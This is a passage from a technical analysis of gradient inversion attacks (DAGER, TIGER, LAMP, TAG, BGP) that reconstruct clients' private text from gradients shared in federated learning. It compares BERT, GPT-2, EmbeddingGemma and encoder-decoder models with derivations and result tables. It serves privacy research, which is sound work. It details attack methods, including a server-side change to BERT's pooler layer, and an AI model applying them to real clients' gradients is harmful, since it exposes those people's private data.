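Without position information, the tokens of two 16-token sentences can be arranged in $32!/2! \approx 1.3 \times 10^{35}$ ways. With BERT's position vectors, the same batch would have at most $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ candidate sentences.

The larger figure counts arrangements of the whole batch, but DAGER's second check can test one sentence at a time. Choosing 16 of the 32 tokens in order gives $32!/16! \approx 1.3 \times 10^{22}$ candidates, which is still too many to enumerate. Even one 16-token sentence, which takes a single test on BERT, has about $2 \times 10^{13}$ possible orders if its words are all different.

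DAGER's exact recovery of single sentences from BERT therefore depends on how BERT encodes position, and would not carry over to an encoder with rotary encoding. For this reason, Kalikman and colleagues left DAGER out of their experiments on EmbeddingGemma, a 300-million-parameter encoder from Google that uses rotary encoding.

### TIGER

TIGER (Kalikman et al., June 2026) avoids enumeration. Like gradient matching, it starts from random embeddings and improves them in small steps. But instead of comparing gradients, it measures how far the resulting vectors lie from the spans that DAGER uses.

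DAGER already computes this distance, and uses it only to accept or reject a candidate. Rejection gives the attacker no information about what to try next. The distance itself is a smooth function of the embedding, so TIGER can calculate which small change would reduce it. Let $\bar z_i^{\,l}$ be the vector of dummy token $i$ that enters block $l$, and $P^l$ the matrix that projects onto the span of that block's query gradient. TIGER minimises

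$$\ell_{\text{forw}} = \sum_{l=1}^{15}\sum_i D\!\left(\frac{\bar z_i^{\,l}}{\lVert \bar z_i^{\,l}\rVert},\,P^l\right)^2, \qquad D(z,P) = \lVert z - zP^{\top}\rVert$$

Dividing each vector by its length matters because a span constrains a vector's direction but not its length. Without this step, the optimiser could reach a distance of zero by shrinking every vector to zero.

In the earlier three-dimensional example, the client's embeddings $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$ span the plane $x + y - z = 0$. A dummy vector at $(1,1,0)$ lies 1.15 from that plane. DAGER would reject it, whereas TIGER uses its loss to move it towards the plane. The nearest point on the plane is $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac23)$, an equal blend of the client's two embeddings that need not be a token's embedding. The first block can't rule out such blends. Later blocks usually can, because their operations are nonlinear and a blend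 that passes through them rarely stays within the client's spans.

This is probably why TIGER's scores rose quickly as Kalikman and colleagues added blocks to the loss, then levelled off at 10 to 15 blocks. The later blocks also supply information about word order, which rotary encoding leaves out of the first block. A word in the wrong place changes the attention scores, which changes every vector in the sentence from the second block onwards.

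The attack needs no second derivatives, because its loss depends on the model's internal vectors rather than its gradients, and it never runs the model past the fifteenth block. It doesn't need the labels or the gradient of the embedding table, but it assumes that the server knows the length of every sentence.

The loss has many poor solutions, so TIGER makes 500 attempts of 3,000 steps each and keeps the one with the lowest loss. To make the random starting vectors resemble real text, Kalikman and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to the embeddings at each position in Wikipedia passages and drew the vectors from it. At the end, TIGER replaces each vector with the token whose embedding points in the most similar direction.

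The client texts in their experiments also came from Wikipedia, which could have given the attack an unfair advantage. However, fitting the distribution to film reviews instead only lowered ROUGE-1 on the encoder from 72.2 to 71.9.

#### Decoders: one token at a time

For a decoder, TIGER works from left to right, as DAGER does. It optimises one vector at a time, starting with the first token's embedding, and fixes each embedding before moving to the next.

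Nothing comes before the first token of a sentence, so every true first token in the batch gives a loss of zero, and the attacker could find the same one repeatedly. From the second sentence on, TIGER therefore penalizes the directions of first tokens it has already recovered. In a test with four sentences and slightly noisy gradients, removing this penalty lowered ROUGE-1 from 54.9 to 32.0.

#### Encoders: the whole batch at once

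For an encoder, the attack has to optimise all the embeddings in the batch together. Because $\ell_{\text{forw}}$ penalises only dummy vectors that lie outside the client's span, the loss is zero even if every dummy sentence is a copy of the same real sentence. In that case, the attacker has recovered one sentence instead of the whole batch.

TIGER therefore adds a loss in the opposite direction, which requires the dummy vectors to cover the client's whole span. Let $\bar Z^l$ be the matrix of dummy vectors at block $l$. The matrix that projects onto their span is

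$$\bar P^l = (\bar Z^l)^{\top}\big(\bar Z^l(\bar Z^l)^{\top} + \lambda I\big)^{-1}\bar Z^l$$

where $\lambda$ is a small number that keeps the inverse stable when some of the vectors nearly coincide. If $u_k^l$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the client's gradient at block $l$, the backward loss is

$$\ell_{\text{back}} = \sum_{l=1}^{15}\sum_k D\big(u_k^l,\,\bar P^l\big)^2$$

and TIGER minimises $\ell_{\text{forw}} + 0.3\,\ell_{\text{back}}$.

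In the three-dimensional example, suppose both dummy tokens end up at $(1,0,1)$. Both lie in the plane, so the forward loss at the first block is zero. But they span only a line, and the unit vector $(-1,2,1)/\sqrt6$ lies in the plane at right angles to it. This vector is at a distance of 1 from the line, so the backward loss is 1. Moving one dummy token to $(0,1,1)$ brings both losses to zero.

The backward loss accounts for much of TIGER's success on encoders. With four passages of 32 tokens, the attack scored 72.2 on ROUGE-1 and 54.1 on ROUGE-L with this loss, but 41.4 and 36.8 without it. Without the loss, none of the ten attacks recovered four different passages, and in three of them all four reconstructions were versions of the same passage.

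### TIGER's results on a decoder and an encoder

Kalikman and colleagues tested TIGER on two models. One was the Gemma 3 decoder on which they reran DAGER, again with next-token prediction. The other was the encoder EmbeddingGemma, with a classification task and random labels. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores for 16-token passages with no noise or other defence, and each score is an average over only ten batches. For the encoder, ROUGE-L follows the slash.

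| Passages per batch | DAGER, decoder | TIGER, decoder | TIGER, encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.7 | 98.8 | 90.8 / 86.7 |
| 2 | 92.2 | 98.9 | 87.8 / 75.9 |
| 4 | 90.6 | 99.1 | 80.9 / 66.6 |
| 8 | 85.8 | 92.2 | 71.0 / 56.7 |
| 16 | not tested | not tested | 60.3 / 50.7 |

TIGER does slightly better than DAGER on the decoder, where there was little room for improvement. The encoder results are more important. Enumeration is infeasible on the encoder even for a single passage, and LAMP's ROUGE-1 stayed below 24 at every batch size, but TIGER recovered most of the words from batches of 16.

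Word order remains the weak point of attacks on encoders, and ordering errors increase with longer sentences rather than larger batches. As the length of a single passage grew from 16 to 128 tokens, ROUGE-1 fell only from 90.8 to 82.1, but ROUGE-L fell from 86.7 to 43.8. The attack found most of the words but put many of them in the wrong places. With the total fixed at 256 tokens, one passage gave a ROUGE-L of 26.5, while 16 passages of 16 tokens gave 50.7. Kalikman and colleagues suggest using a language model to reorder the words afterwards, as LAMP does.

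The gap between the last two columns reflects more than the effect of bidirectional context on the attack, because the decoder is more than ten times the size of the encoder and the training tasks differ. An experiment on the decoder alone comes closer to isolating that effect. Kalikman and colleagues attacked the decoder as if it were an encoder, optimising all the embeddings together and adding the backward loss. ROUGE-1 fell from 54.9 to 30.8 on four passages of 16 tokens, with slightly noisy gradients for both attacks. The model and the text were the same, so the drop comes from the attack ignoring the causal order.

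The joint attack scored nearly the same as the left-to-right attack without its penalty on repeated first words, which scored 32.0. Working from left to right therefore helps only if the attacker gets the sentence openings right. The experiment also used noisy gradients, and the gap might be smaller without the noise.

TIGER and DAGER have no encoder result in common, because Kalikman and colleagues didn't test BERT. DAGER recovers single BERT sentences exactly, and TIGER doesn't do so for single EmbeddingGemma passages, but BERT and EmbeddingGemma encode position differently and the texts differ. With a large batch on BERT, an attacker might do best by using DAGER's word lists to limit which tokens TIGER can choose, though this wasn't tested in any of the experiments.

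### A leak in BERT's pooler layer

Some encoders also have a "pooler" layer that an attacker can exploit. When BERT classifies a sentence, this layer multiplies the final vector of the special first token by a weight matrix and applies an activation function (tanh). A classifier layer then turns the result into class scores. Li, Liu and Lei (2023), in *Beyond Gradient and Priors in Privacy Attacks*, point out that these layers sit at the end of the model, so an attacker can treat them as a separate two-layer network whose input is one vector per sentence. The attack, which Meerza and colleagues call BGP, first recovers the directions of these vectors and then uses them to guide gradient matching.

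Like an attention gradient, the pooler's gradient mixes the vectors of all the sentences, so BGP separates them with a three-way table of numbers. Let $x_i$ be the vector of sentence $i$ that enters the pooler, $r_i$ the model's error on that sentence, and $\sigma$ the activation function. If the pooler has many units with random weights $w$, each unit's gradient gives a sample of the same function at a different $w$, and from these samples the attacker can estimate

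$$\sum_{i=1}^{B} r_i\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma^{(3)}(w^{\top}x_i)\big]\;x_i\otimes x_i\otimes x_i$$

The last factor is a table whose entries are products of three entries of $x_i$, and $\sigma^{(3)}$ is the third derivative of the activation function. If the vectors are linearly independent, a sum of such tables splits into its terms in only one way, so the attacker can separate the sentences. The method gives each vector's direction but not its length. The attacker then runs LAMP with an extra term that favors dummy sentences whose pooler input points in the recovered direction.

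The improvement over LAMP alone was small on a BERT that kept its original tanh activation function. Averaged over batches of one to eight sentences, ROUGE-1 rose by 0.25 points on CoLA, 3.1 on SST-2 and 1.7 on Rotten Tomatoes. Replacing tanh with SeLU, another standard activation function, raised the gains to between 7 and 8 points on all three datasets.

Recovering the directions more accurately did not reliably improve the reconstructed text. With ReLU, the recovered directions on CoLA had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the true ones, but ROUGE-1 rose by only 0.7. With SeLU, the similarity was 0.87, but the gain was ten times as large. Li and colleagues do not explain this difference.

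The low baseline may also exaggerate the gains. On two CoLA sentences, LAMP scored 57.2 in these experiments and BGP with SeLU scored 69.5. *DAGER* reports 77.8 for LAMP's better version on BERT at the same batch size. Li and colleagues fine-tuned their model for two epochs before attacking it, so the two papers used different weights, but the difference between their LAMP scores is larger than the gain from the pooler.

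The attack also requires more than an honest-but-curious server can do. BERT's pooler has 768 units, too few for an accurate estimate, so Li and colleagues widened it to the size of the vocabulary and gave the extra units random weights. A server would have to send clients this altered model. They argue that the change is unobtrusive and still lets the model train normally, but a client that compared the model with the standard BERT would notice a layer about forty times its usual width. For batches of more than one sentence, they also matched the recovered directions to the sentences by comparing them with the true vectors. A real attacker doesn't have those vectors and would need to try the possible orders.

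The pooler leak has little to do with bidirectional context. RoBERTa has no pooler, but its classifier has two layers, and Li and colleagues attacked the first in the same way. The results were poor, with a ROUGE-1 of 17.4 on CoLA against 15.5 for LAMP, partly because the team had no suitable language model with RoBERTa's vocabulary. In principle, a decoder with a two-layer classifier would have the same weakness, but GPT-2's usual classifier has only one layer.

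## Why does gradient matching do better on BERT than on GPT-2?

Search attacks recover more text from decoders than from encoders, but gradient matching shows the opposite pattern. TAG and LAMP, which adjust dummy embeddings until the resulting gradient resembles the client's, both score much higher on BERT than on GPT-2. The advantage may not hold for encoders in general, because nearly all of the evidence comes from BERT and its close relatives, and LAMP recovered almost nothing from a newer encoder in 2026.

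### The gap on the same data

*DAGER* ran TAG and LAMP as baselines on GPT-2 base and BERT base, with the same datasets, a two-class task and 2,500 optimisation steps. Both models have 12 layers, 12 attention heads and a hidden dimension of 768, so size can't explain the difference in results. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores.

| Dataset | Attack | Model | 1 sentence | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
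| CoLA | TAG | GPT-2 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 5.3 |
| CoLA | TAG | BERT | 78.9 | 68.9 | 56.3 | 45.9 |
| CoLA | LAMP | GPT-2 | 73.3 | 26.8 | 13.4 | 8.9 |
| CoLA | LAMP | BERT | 89.6 | 77.8 | 66.2 | 52.9 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | TAG | GPT-2 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | TAG | BERT | 60.1 | 49.2 | 33.7 | 25.4 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | LAMP | GPT-2 | 31.4 | 11.2 | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | LAMP | BERT | 64.7 | 46.4 | 35.1 | 27.3 |

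TAG fails on GPT-2 at every batch size. LAMP does fairly well on single short sentences, but adding a second sentence lowers its CoLA score by almost two-thirds. On BERT, the same change lowers its score by about 12 points.

The gap in word order is smaller. For single CoLA sentences, LAMP's ROUGE-2 was 43.3 on GPT-2 and 51.9 on BERT, each with a margin of error of about seven points. LAMP's errors on GPT-2 are mostly wrong words. In one example, apparently from GPT-2, it turned "Sarah devoured the cakes in the kitchen last night" into "Sarah imaginary even kitchen dev devoured cakes last night".

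DAGER's search recovered every CoLA batch in the table exactly, so the missing words are present in GPT-2's gradients. Gradient matching therefore scores low because its optimiser fails to find the text, and several differences between the two models could explain this.

### Settings tuned on BERT

Balunović and colleagues chose the settings for TAG and LAMP with a grid search on BERT base, then used them on every other network. Even BERT large, which has the same design, needed a different optimiser, a new learning rate and more steps. *DAGER* took its settings from the original papers and mentions no new search for GPT-2. The LAMP scores on BERT in *DAGER* match those of Balunović and colleagues to within 0.2 points. The table therefore compares a tuned attack on BERT with the same attack carried over to GPT-2.

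This may explain much of TAG's failure, because TAG's distance depends on the size of the gradients. On a fine-tuned BERT, whose gradients are smaller, TAG's ROUGE-1 on CoLA fell from 78.9 to 40.2, while the cosine version of LAMP, which does not depend on gradient size, lost only about four points. The single-sentence results on GPT-2 look like a more extreme case of the same pattern, since TAG fails there and the cosine version of LAMP still works.

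TAG is also sensitive to the model's weights. Deng and colleagues attacked one CoLA sentence on a six-layer TinyBERT with random weights. Raising the standard deviation of the weights from 0.01 to 0.03 lowered ROUGE-1 from 54.5 to 35.7. One sentence is weak evidence, but both runs used the same architecture.

Gradient size can't be the whole explanation. *DAGER* reports whichever version of LAMP scored higher, so the cosine version scored at most 26.8 on GPT-2 with batches of two CoLA sentences. It scored 74.4 on BERT at that batch size. A proper test would repeat the grid search on GPT-2, which none of these papers did.

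### The causal mask

The most obvious possible cause is the attention mask, which separates the two designs. Every dummy word in BERT influences almost the whole gradient, but a late word in GPT-2 doesn't affect the vectors of the words before it. The optimiser may therefore get a weaker signal about some words than about others in GPT-2.

But the same fact could make GPT-2 easier to attack, because the optimiser could recover the beginning of a sentence while the later words are still wrong. The theory doesn't clearly show which model should be easier to attack.

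A simple experiment could settle this. Gradient matching works on models with random weights, so a researcher could attack the same random weights with and without the causal mask, keeping the vocabulary, classifier and attack settings fixed. There appears to be no published comparison that changes only the mask.

*How Does a Deep Learning Model Architecture Impact Its Privacy?* (2022) did something closer to this with images, comparing transformers with convolutional networks, an older design that uses small local filters. It paired models of similar size, trained each pair with the same recipe and attacked them with the same settings. On small images, the reconstructions from a 28-million-weight transformer had a structural similarity of 0.99 to the originals, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.09 for a 24-million-weight convolutional network. The study then attacked another image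 transformer using the gradients of one module at a time to see which parts leaked most.

Even those matched pairs differ in many components at once. Comparing masks could be much cleaner, because the mask has no weights and a researcher can switch it without changing anything else.

### Where the classifier reads the sentence

BERT's classifier reads the first position and GPT-2's usually reads the last. BERT also has the pooler layer, whose gradient keeps more information about the separate sentences in a batch.

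Let $h_i$ be the vector that the model reads for sentence $i$, and $r_i$ the error in the predicted probability of the first class. GPT-2's classifier has a weight matrix $C$ with one row per class. Leaving out the averaging over the batch, its gradient with two classes is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial C} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} \sum_{i=1}^{B} r_i\, h_i^{\top}$$

The second row is the negative of the first, so this layer gives the attacker one blend of all the sentence vectors, however many sentences there are. The gradient of BERT's pooler weights $W$ is

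$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W} = \sum_{i=1}^{B} \delta_i\, h_i^{\top}, \qquad \delta_i = r_i\,(c_1 - c_2) \odot \big(1 - \tanh^2(W h_i)\big)$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the classifier's weights for the two classes, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. (The formula leaves out the pooler's bias.) The column $\delta_i$ is different for each sentence, so with eight sentences this gradient can have rank eight.

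For one sentence, both models' gradients reveal the direction of $h$. For two or more, only BERT's top layers keep the sentences apart, which would fit LAMP's sudden drop on GPT-2 at a batch size of two. This explanation is conjecture. The attention layers below also keep the sentences apart, and the attacks match those gradients too. The explanation also doesn't account for TAG's failure on single sentences. Removing BERT's pooler or adding one to GPT-2 could test it, but none of these papers reports either experiment.

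### Vocabulary, embeddings and normalisation

GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens and BERT has 30,522, so a slightly wrong embedding could be matched to more wrong tokens in GPT-2. Deng and colleagues ran the only direct test of vocabulary size. Reconstruction was better with the smaller vocabulary, but they changed more than the vocabulary's size.

The kind of tokens may matter as much as their number. GPT-2 has separate tokens for "the", "The" and "THE", and for the same word with and without a space in front. The version of BERT in these experiments converts everything to lower case and uses one token for all of these. Wang and Li, in *Data Reconstruction and Protection in Federated Learning for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, ran LAMP on the largest GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion weights. For "the problem is easy to solve the question", the attack returned "THE problem Is solvethe question easy".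 It found most of the words but often the wrong variant, and the missing space makes "solve" and "the" count as one wrong word.

RoBERTa offers a rough test of whether the vocabulary matters, because it has BERT's architecture with GPT-2's word pieces. LAMP also did poorly on RoBERTa, scoring only 15.5 on CoLA in the pooler experiments by Li and colleagues. The lack of a suitable language model probably explains little of that failure, since LAMP still reached a ROUGE-1 of 86.7 on BERT without one. RoBERTa's weights also differ from BERT's, so this doesn't isolate the effect of the vocabulary. RoBERTa's gradients do contain the text, since GRAB recovered much of it from RoBERTa large.

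The scale of the embeddings is another possible reason. TAG and LAMP start from vectors drawn from a standard normal distribution, which in 768 dimensions are about 28 units long regardless of how long the model's real embeddings are. LAMP, unlike TAG, corrects for this with a penalty on length, and removing the penalty lowered its ROUGE-1 on BERT from 89.6 to 84.5.

Kalikman and colleagues found that the starting point of their attack, TIGER, mattered much more on a decoder than on an encoder, though TIGER doesn't match gradients. When they drew each coordinate of the starting vectors independently instead of imitating real text, ROUGE-1 fell from 54.9 to 24.3 on the Gemma 3 decoder, but only from 72.2 to 68.8 on the encoder EmbeddingGemma. The decoder test also used slightly noisy gradients, which may have made a good start more important.

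Long dummy vectors could do more damage in GPT-2 because of where it normalises. If LN stands for layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size, the attention step turns a vector $x$ into

$$\text{BERT: } \mathrm{LN}\big(x + \mathrm{Attn}(x)\big), \qquad \text{GPT-2: } x + \mathrm{Attn}\big(\mathrm{LN}(x)\big)$$

BERT also normalises the embeddings before the first block, which removes most of the effect of their length. In GPT-2, doubling the length of every $x$ leaves the attention output unchanged, so attention contributes half as much to the sum relative to $x$. Overlong dummy embeddings could therefore outweigh the information each word receives from the others, making the gradients very different from the client's. This too is conjecture, but it would be easy to test by starting the attack on GPT-2 from vectors of realistic length.

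### Known labels

LAMP assumes that the attacker knows the labels. This can't explain the gap in the table, because both models had the same two-class task, but it is why LAMP has no scores for decoders on their usual task, next-token prediction.

In next-token prediction, the labels are the client's text shifted by one token, so an attacker who knows the labels only has to find the first token.

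Kalikman and colleagues tried a version of LAMP without labels on the Gemma 3 decoder, and it scored zero on ROUGE-1 even for a single passage. An attack could instead fit the labels along with the text, as TAG does, but it would have far more unknowns to solve for. Gemma's vocabulary has about 262,000 tokens, so a 16-token passage needs roughly four million label probabilities, compared with about 41,000 numbers for the embeddings. TAG and LAMP were designed for tasks with a handful of labels, and neither has a fair score on next-token prediction, the task that most decoders train on.

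### Client gradients computed with dropout off

Wang and Li found an error in the code behind LAMP and several well-known image attacks. These attacks use the software library PyTorch, which runs a model in either training mode or evaluation mode, with dropout active only in training mode. A real client computes its gradient in training mode, but in every implementation Wang and Li examined where the two modes differ, the code switched the model to evaluation mode before computing the client's gradient.

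The error makes the attack easier, because dropout normally stops even the correct text from reproducing the client's gradient. Wang and Li illustrate this with a single linear unit trained on squared error. If $I_i$ is an input, $w_i$ its weight and $p_i$ the probability that dropout leaves the input on, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial E_{\text{dropout}}}{\partial w_i}\right] = \frac{\partial E_{\text{ordinary}}}{\partial w_i} + w_i\,p_i(1-p_i)\,I_i^2$$

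The average gradient under dropout differs from the ordinary gradient by the last term. The client also sends only one random draw, which can be far from the average.

They corrected the one or two lines of code responsible and reran LAMP on BERT base with its usual dropout rate of 0.1. The attacker controls its own copy of the model, so it can compute the dummy gradient with dropout on or off. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores. SQuAD is a question-answering dataset with much longer texts.

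| Dataset | With the error | Corrected, attacker's dropout on | Corrected, attacker's dropout off |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 90.0 | 50.0 | 80.0 |
| SST-2 | 73.7 | 22.2 | 33.3 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 65.4 | 15.1 | 47.1 |
| SQuAD | 79.1 | 53.2 | 65.4 |

The attack works better with the attacker's own dropout turned off, which avoids adding a second source of randomness. Even then, it recovered little of the word order. ROUGE-2 fell from 44.4 to 11.1 on CoLA and to zero on SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes. At a dropout rate of 0.3, the best corrected ROUGE-1 scores were between 30 and 50. Each score appears to come from a single example, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

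The error doesn't explain the gap between BERT and GPT-2, because the gap was already there with dropout off. Wang and Li also ran LAMP on one sentence from each dataset in evaluation mode for both models:

| Text | BERT base, ROUGE-1 | GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights), ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| "julie felt hot" (CoLA) | 100 | 0 |
| A 14-word review (SST-2) | 100 | 41.7 |
| "the movie is well done, but slow." (Rotten Tomatoes) | 100 | 92.3 |
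| A question with its context (SQuAD) | 88.2 | 21.7 |

Gradient matching did worse on GPT-2 each time, but the scores vary so widely that four texts are too few to estimate the average well. This GPT-2 is also more than ten times the size of BERT base, and the TAG and LAMP results conflict on whether larger models leak more. *A Unified Masked Jigsaw Puzzle Framework for Vision and Language Models* (2026), which ran TAG on Yelp reviews, describes BERT base as harder to attack than a smaller transformer.

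After the correction, the attack recovered almost no text from GPT-2. For "the problem is easy to solve the question", the attack, with its own dropout turned off, returned "Changing problemIt problem knocking repo arisen", which contains one correct word.

Wang and Li tested only LAMP, which does not account for dropout, so their results don't justify their conclusion that federated fine-tuning is already robust and that clients have no immediate need for a dedicated defence. Feng and colleagues point out that the server knows the dropout rate and which layers use it, so it lacks only the pattern of switched-off units. Their attack, GRAB, solves for that pattern and recovers short sentences well with dropout on.

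### An encoder that LAMP could not match

Bidirectional context alone doesn't seem to make gradients easy to match, because LAMP does poorly on another bidirectional encoder, EmbeddingGemma. When Kalikman and colleagues tried it there, it scored 9.8 on ROUGE-1 for a single 16-token passage, compared with 89.6 for a single CoLA sentence on BERT. TIGER recovered most of the words in the same EmbeddingGemma test, so the gradient contained enough information to reconstruct most of the text.

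Even 9.8 may overstate what LAMP recovered. Its score rose with passage length, from 9.8 at 16 tokens to 17.6 at 64 and 26.8 at 256, whereas on BERT longer texts are harder for LAMP. The score probably rose because a longer reconstruction shares more common words with the original by chance.

Kalikman and colleagues retuned LAMP for EmbeddingGemma. They started the attack from the true embeddings plus random noise, increased the noise until the attack failed, and ran a grid search at the highest noise level where it still recovered something. This search favours settings that work when the attack starts near the right answer, and these may not be the best ones for a random start. They also replaced the original attack's GPT-2 language model with the much stronger four-billion-weight Gemma 3. Even with the search's limitation, LAMP got more help on EmbeddingGemma than on GPT-2.

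EmbeddingGemma has BERT's bidirectional attention, but its vocabulary is more than eight times as large, and its position encoding, normalisation and training also differ. Position encoding is unlikely to explain the low ROUGE-1, which ignores word order. Vocabulary size fits better, since LAMP scored highest on BERT, which has the fewest tokens, and lowest on EmbeddingGemma, which has the most. GPT-2 and RoBERTa fall in between, but LAMP scored 73.3 on one and 15.5 on the other with nearly the same vocabulary, so size alone can't explain the scores.

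The idea that encoders are easy to match is based on high scores from BERT base, BERT large and TinyBERT, which imitates BERT and shares its vocabulary. Gradient matching works well on these models with attack settings tuned on BERT. LAMP did better on GPT-2, a decoder, than on EmbeddingGemma, an encoder, so bidirectional context alone does not make a model easy to match.

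## What does cross-attention change in an encoder-decoder model?

In an encoder-decoder model, cross-attention makes every target word depend on the whole source text. Meerza and colleagues argue that this makes such models harder to invert, but they do not derive the cross-attention gradients. *DAGER* reports no encoder-decoder experiments.

Based on the equations, the source appears to be about as exposed as text in an encoder-only model, and an attacker may be able to rebuild the target from left to right without knowing the source. The rank limits and target search derived here are theoretical, and no published attack appears to have tested them.

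### What each gradient contains

Suppose a training pair has $m$ source tokens and $n$ target tokens. Let $H$ be the encoder's output, with one row per source token, and $S$ the decoder's vectors as they enter cross-attention, with one row per target position. The queries come from the target, and the keys and values come from the source:

$$Q = SW_Q, \qquad K = HW_K, \qquad V = HW_V$$

As in self-attention, the gradient of each weight matrix is its transposed input times the gradient at its output:

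$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_Q} = S^{\top}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial Q}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_K} = H^{\top}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial K}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_V} = H^{\top}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial V}$$

In cross-attention, the columns of the query gradient are weighted sums of target vectors, while the columns of the key and value gradients are weighted sums of source vectors. In self-attention, the columns of all three gradients are weighted sums of the same vectors.

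To run a span check, the attacker first has to compute a candidate vector, and how much text that requires depends on the matrix.

| Weights | What each input vector depends on |
|---|---|
| Encoder, first block | one source token |
| Encoder, second block | the whole source |
| Decoder, first block, self-attention | one target token |
| Decoder, first block, cross-attention queries | the target up to that position |
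| Decoder, every block, cross-attention keys and values | the whole source |
| Decoder, second block, self-attention | the target up to that position, and the whole source |

### Short targets limit the rank

The theorem behind the span check requires the gradient at a layer's output to have full rank. For the cross-attention keys and values, full rank is $m$, and the gradient may not reach it when the target is short.

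Attention divides the values among $h$ heads. Head $i$ has an $n \times m$ matrix of attention weights $A_i$, with one row per target position, and its output is $O_i = A_iV_i$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial V_i} = A_i^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial O_i}$$

The last factor has only $n$ rows, so the product has rank at most $n$. The gradient at the full value layer puts the $h$ heads side by side, which gives

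$$\mathrm{rank}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_V}\right) \le \min(m,\; hn)$$

Classification with T5 can run into this limit because the target is only a label word. If that word is one token followed by an end marker, the target has two tokens. T5-base has 12 heads, so the value gradient has rank at most 24. The vectors of a 30-token source normally span 30 dimensions, so the full-rank condition fails and the real source vectors would generally fail the span check.

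The cause is easiest to see with one head and one target token. If the token's attention weights over three source tokens are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, every column of the value gradient is a multiple of

$$0.5\,h_1 + 0.3\,h_2 + 0.2\,h_3$$

where $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ are the rows of $H$. The attacker learns the direction of this average but cannot confirm any of the three vectors in it.

The next table applies the limit to some typical text lengths with 12 heads.

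| Task | Source tokens | Target tokens | $hn$ | Can the rank reach $m$? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling a sentence | 30 | 2 | 24 | no |
| Translating a sentence | 30 | 30 | 360 | yes |
| Short summary of a document | 512 | 40 | 480 | no |
| Longer summary of a document | 512 | 60 | 720 | yes |

In a batch, the limit applies to each pair separately because a target attends only to its own source. A long target in one pair therefore does not enlarge the span for another pair's source.

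The key gradient also contains only differences between source vectors. The attention weights at a target position sum to one, so adding the same amount to all of that position's scores leaves the weights unchanged, and the gradients with respect to those scores sum to zero. For one pair, the key gradient's rank is at most $m - 1$ however long the target is. A single source vector would normally fail the check, so an attacker should use the value gradient instead.

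A short source similarly limits the rank of the query gradient to at most $\min(n, h(m-1))$, where $n$ is the number of target tokens, $m$ the number of source tokens and $h$ the number of heads. If the source is a four-token instruction and the target is a 100-token answer, the rank is at most 36 with 12 heads, so many of the target vectors would fall outside the gradient's span.

An attacker may be able to get around the limit on the value gradient by combining decoder blocks. *BART* (2019) describes another encoder-decoder model in which each decoder layer attends to the encoder's final layer, as in the original Transformer. The value gradients from all the decoder blocks therefore mix the same source vectors, and an attacker can put them side by side. In the example with two target tokens, the 12 decoder blocks of T5 base raise the limit from 24 to $12 \times 24 = 288$, far more than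 the 30 dimensions needed. However, heads with similar attention patterns contribute nearly the same directions, so some of the 30 could be too weak to tell from rounding error.

### The encoder's own gradients

An attacker usually doesn't need cross-attention to recover the source, because the encoder has its own attention weights. The query gradient of the encoder's first block directly combines the source embeddings, so the attacker can check the vocabulary one token at a time, as with BERT. This works only if the loss depends on every source token, which it should because each target position attends to the whole source.

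The rank limit on cross-attention does not carry over to the encoder's first block, even when the target is very short. BERT has a tighter bottleneck because its classifier reads only the first position, so the query gradient of the last block has rank one for a single sentence. In the first block, however, the loss depends on every token's query through the blocks above, and *DAGER* recovers single sentences from BERT exactly. In an encoder-decoder model, the decoder reads all of the encoder's output positions, so the loss depends directly on more of them than in BERT.

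The second encoder block then allows the same whole-sentence check as in an encoder-only model. The encoder doesn't depend on the target, so cross-attention doesn't add any candidates to the search for the source. The search still takes a lot of computation, for the same reason as on BERT.

If the client freezes the encoder and the embedding table and trains only the decoder, it sends no gradient that mixes individual source embeddings. The cross-attention gradients still contain the encoder's output vectors, but each of those depends on the whole source, so the attacker can't test one source token at a time. The rank limit would matter most in this case.

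### Target words mixed with the source

Meerza and colleagues say that cross-attention causes "entanglement", which makes it harder to evaluate token candidates in isolation. They also say that the gradient has the same linear structure in all three architectures, and they base their attack on that structure. Both statements can be true because the entanglement affects only some of the gradients. An attacker can still test single tokens in the first block of the encoder or decoder, where cross-attention has not yet mixed the two texts.

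Source information enters the decoder's vectors at the first cross-attention step. When the model translates "That is good." into "Das ist gut.", for example, the decoder's vector for "ist" then includes a weighted average of the encoder's vectors for "That is good." DAGER normally tests a guessed prefix using the vectors that enter the second block, which in this model already include source information. If an attacker correctly guesses "Das ist" but believes the source is "This is good.", they compute a different vector for "ist", and the correct prefix fails the test.

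If $u_1, \dots, u_t$ are the tokens the decoder has read up to position $t$, the vector entering its second block has the form

$$s_t^{(2)} = F(u_1, \dots, u_t;\, H)$$

and each row of $H$ depends on every source token. Testing a target prefix at this point therefore requires a complete and correct source.

Because the source does not depend on the target, an attacker can find the source first, compute $H$ once, and then search for the target as on GPT-2. With 1,000 candidate sources and 700 target prefixes, this takes about 1,700 tests, while guessing both texts together would take 700,000.

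This order works only if the attacker recovers the source exactly, since one wrong source word changes $H$, which changes every target vector from the second decoder block on. DAGER mostly failed against BERT on batches of eight film reviews, so an attack on a similar batch of source texts would probably recover few of them correctly.

Kalikman and colleagues run TIGER from left to right on decoders. It would face the same obstacle on the target sequence, because an attacker can use the spans after the first decoder block only if they already have the source sequence.

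### A prefix test in the first decoder block

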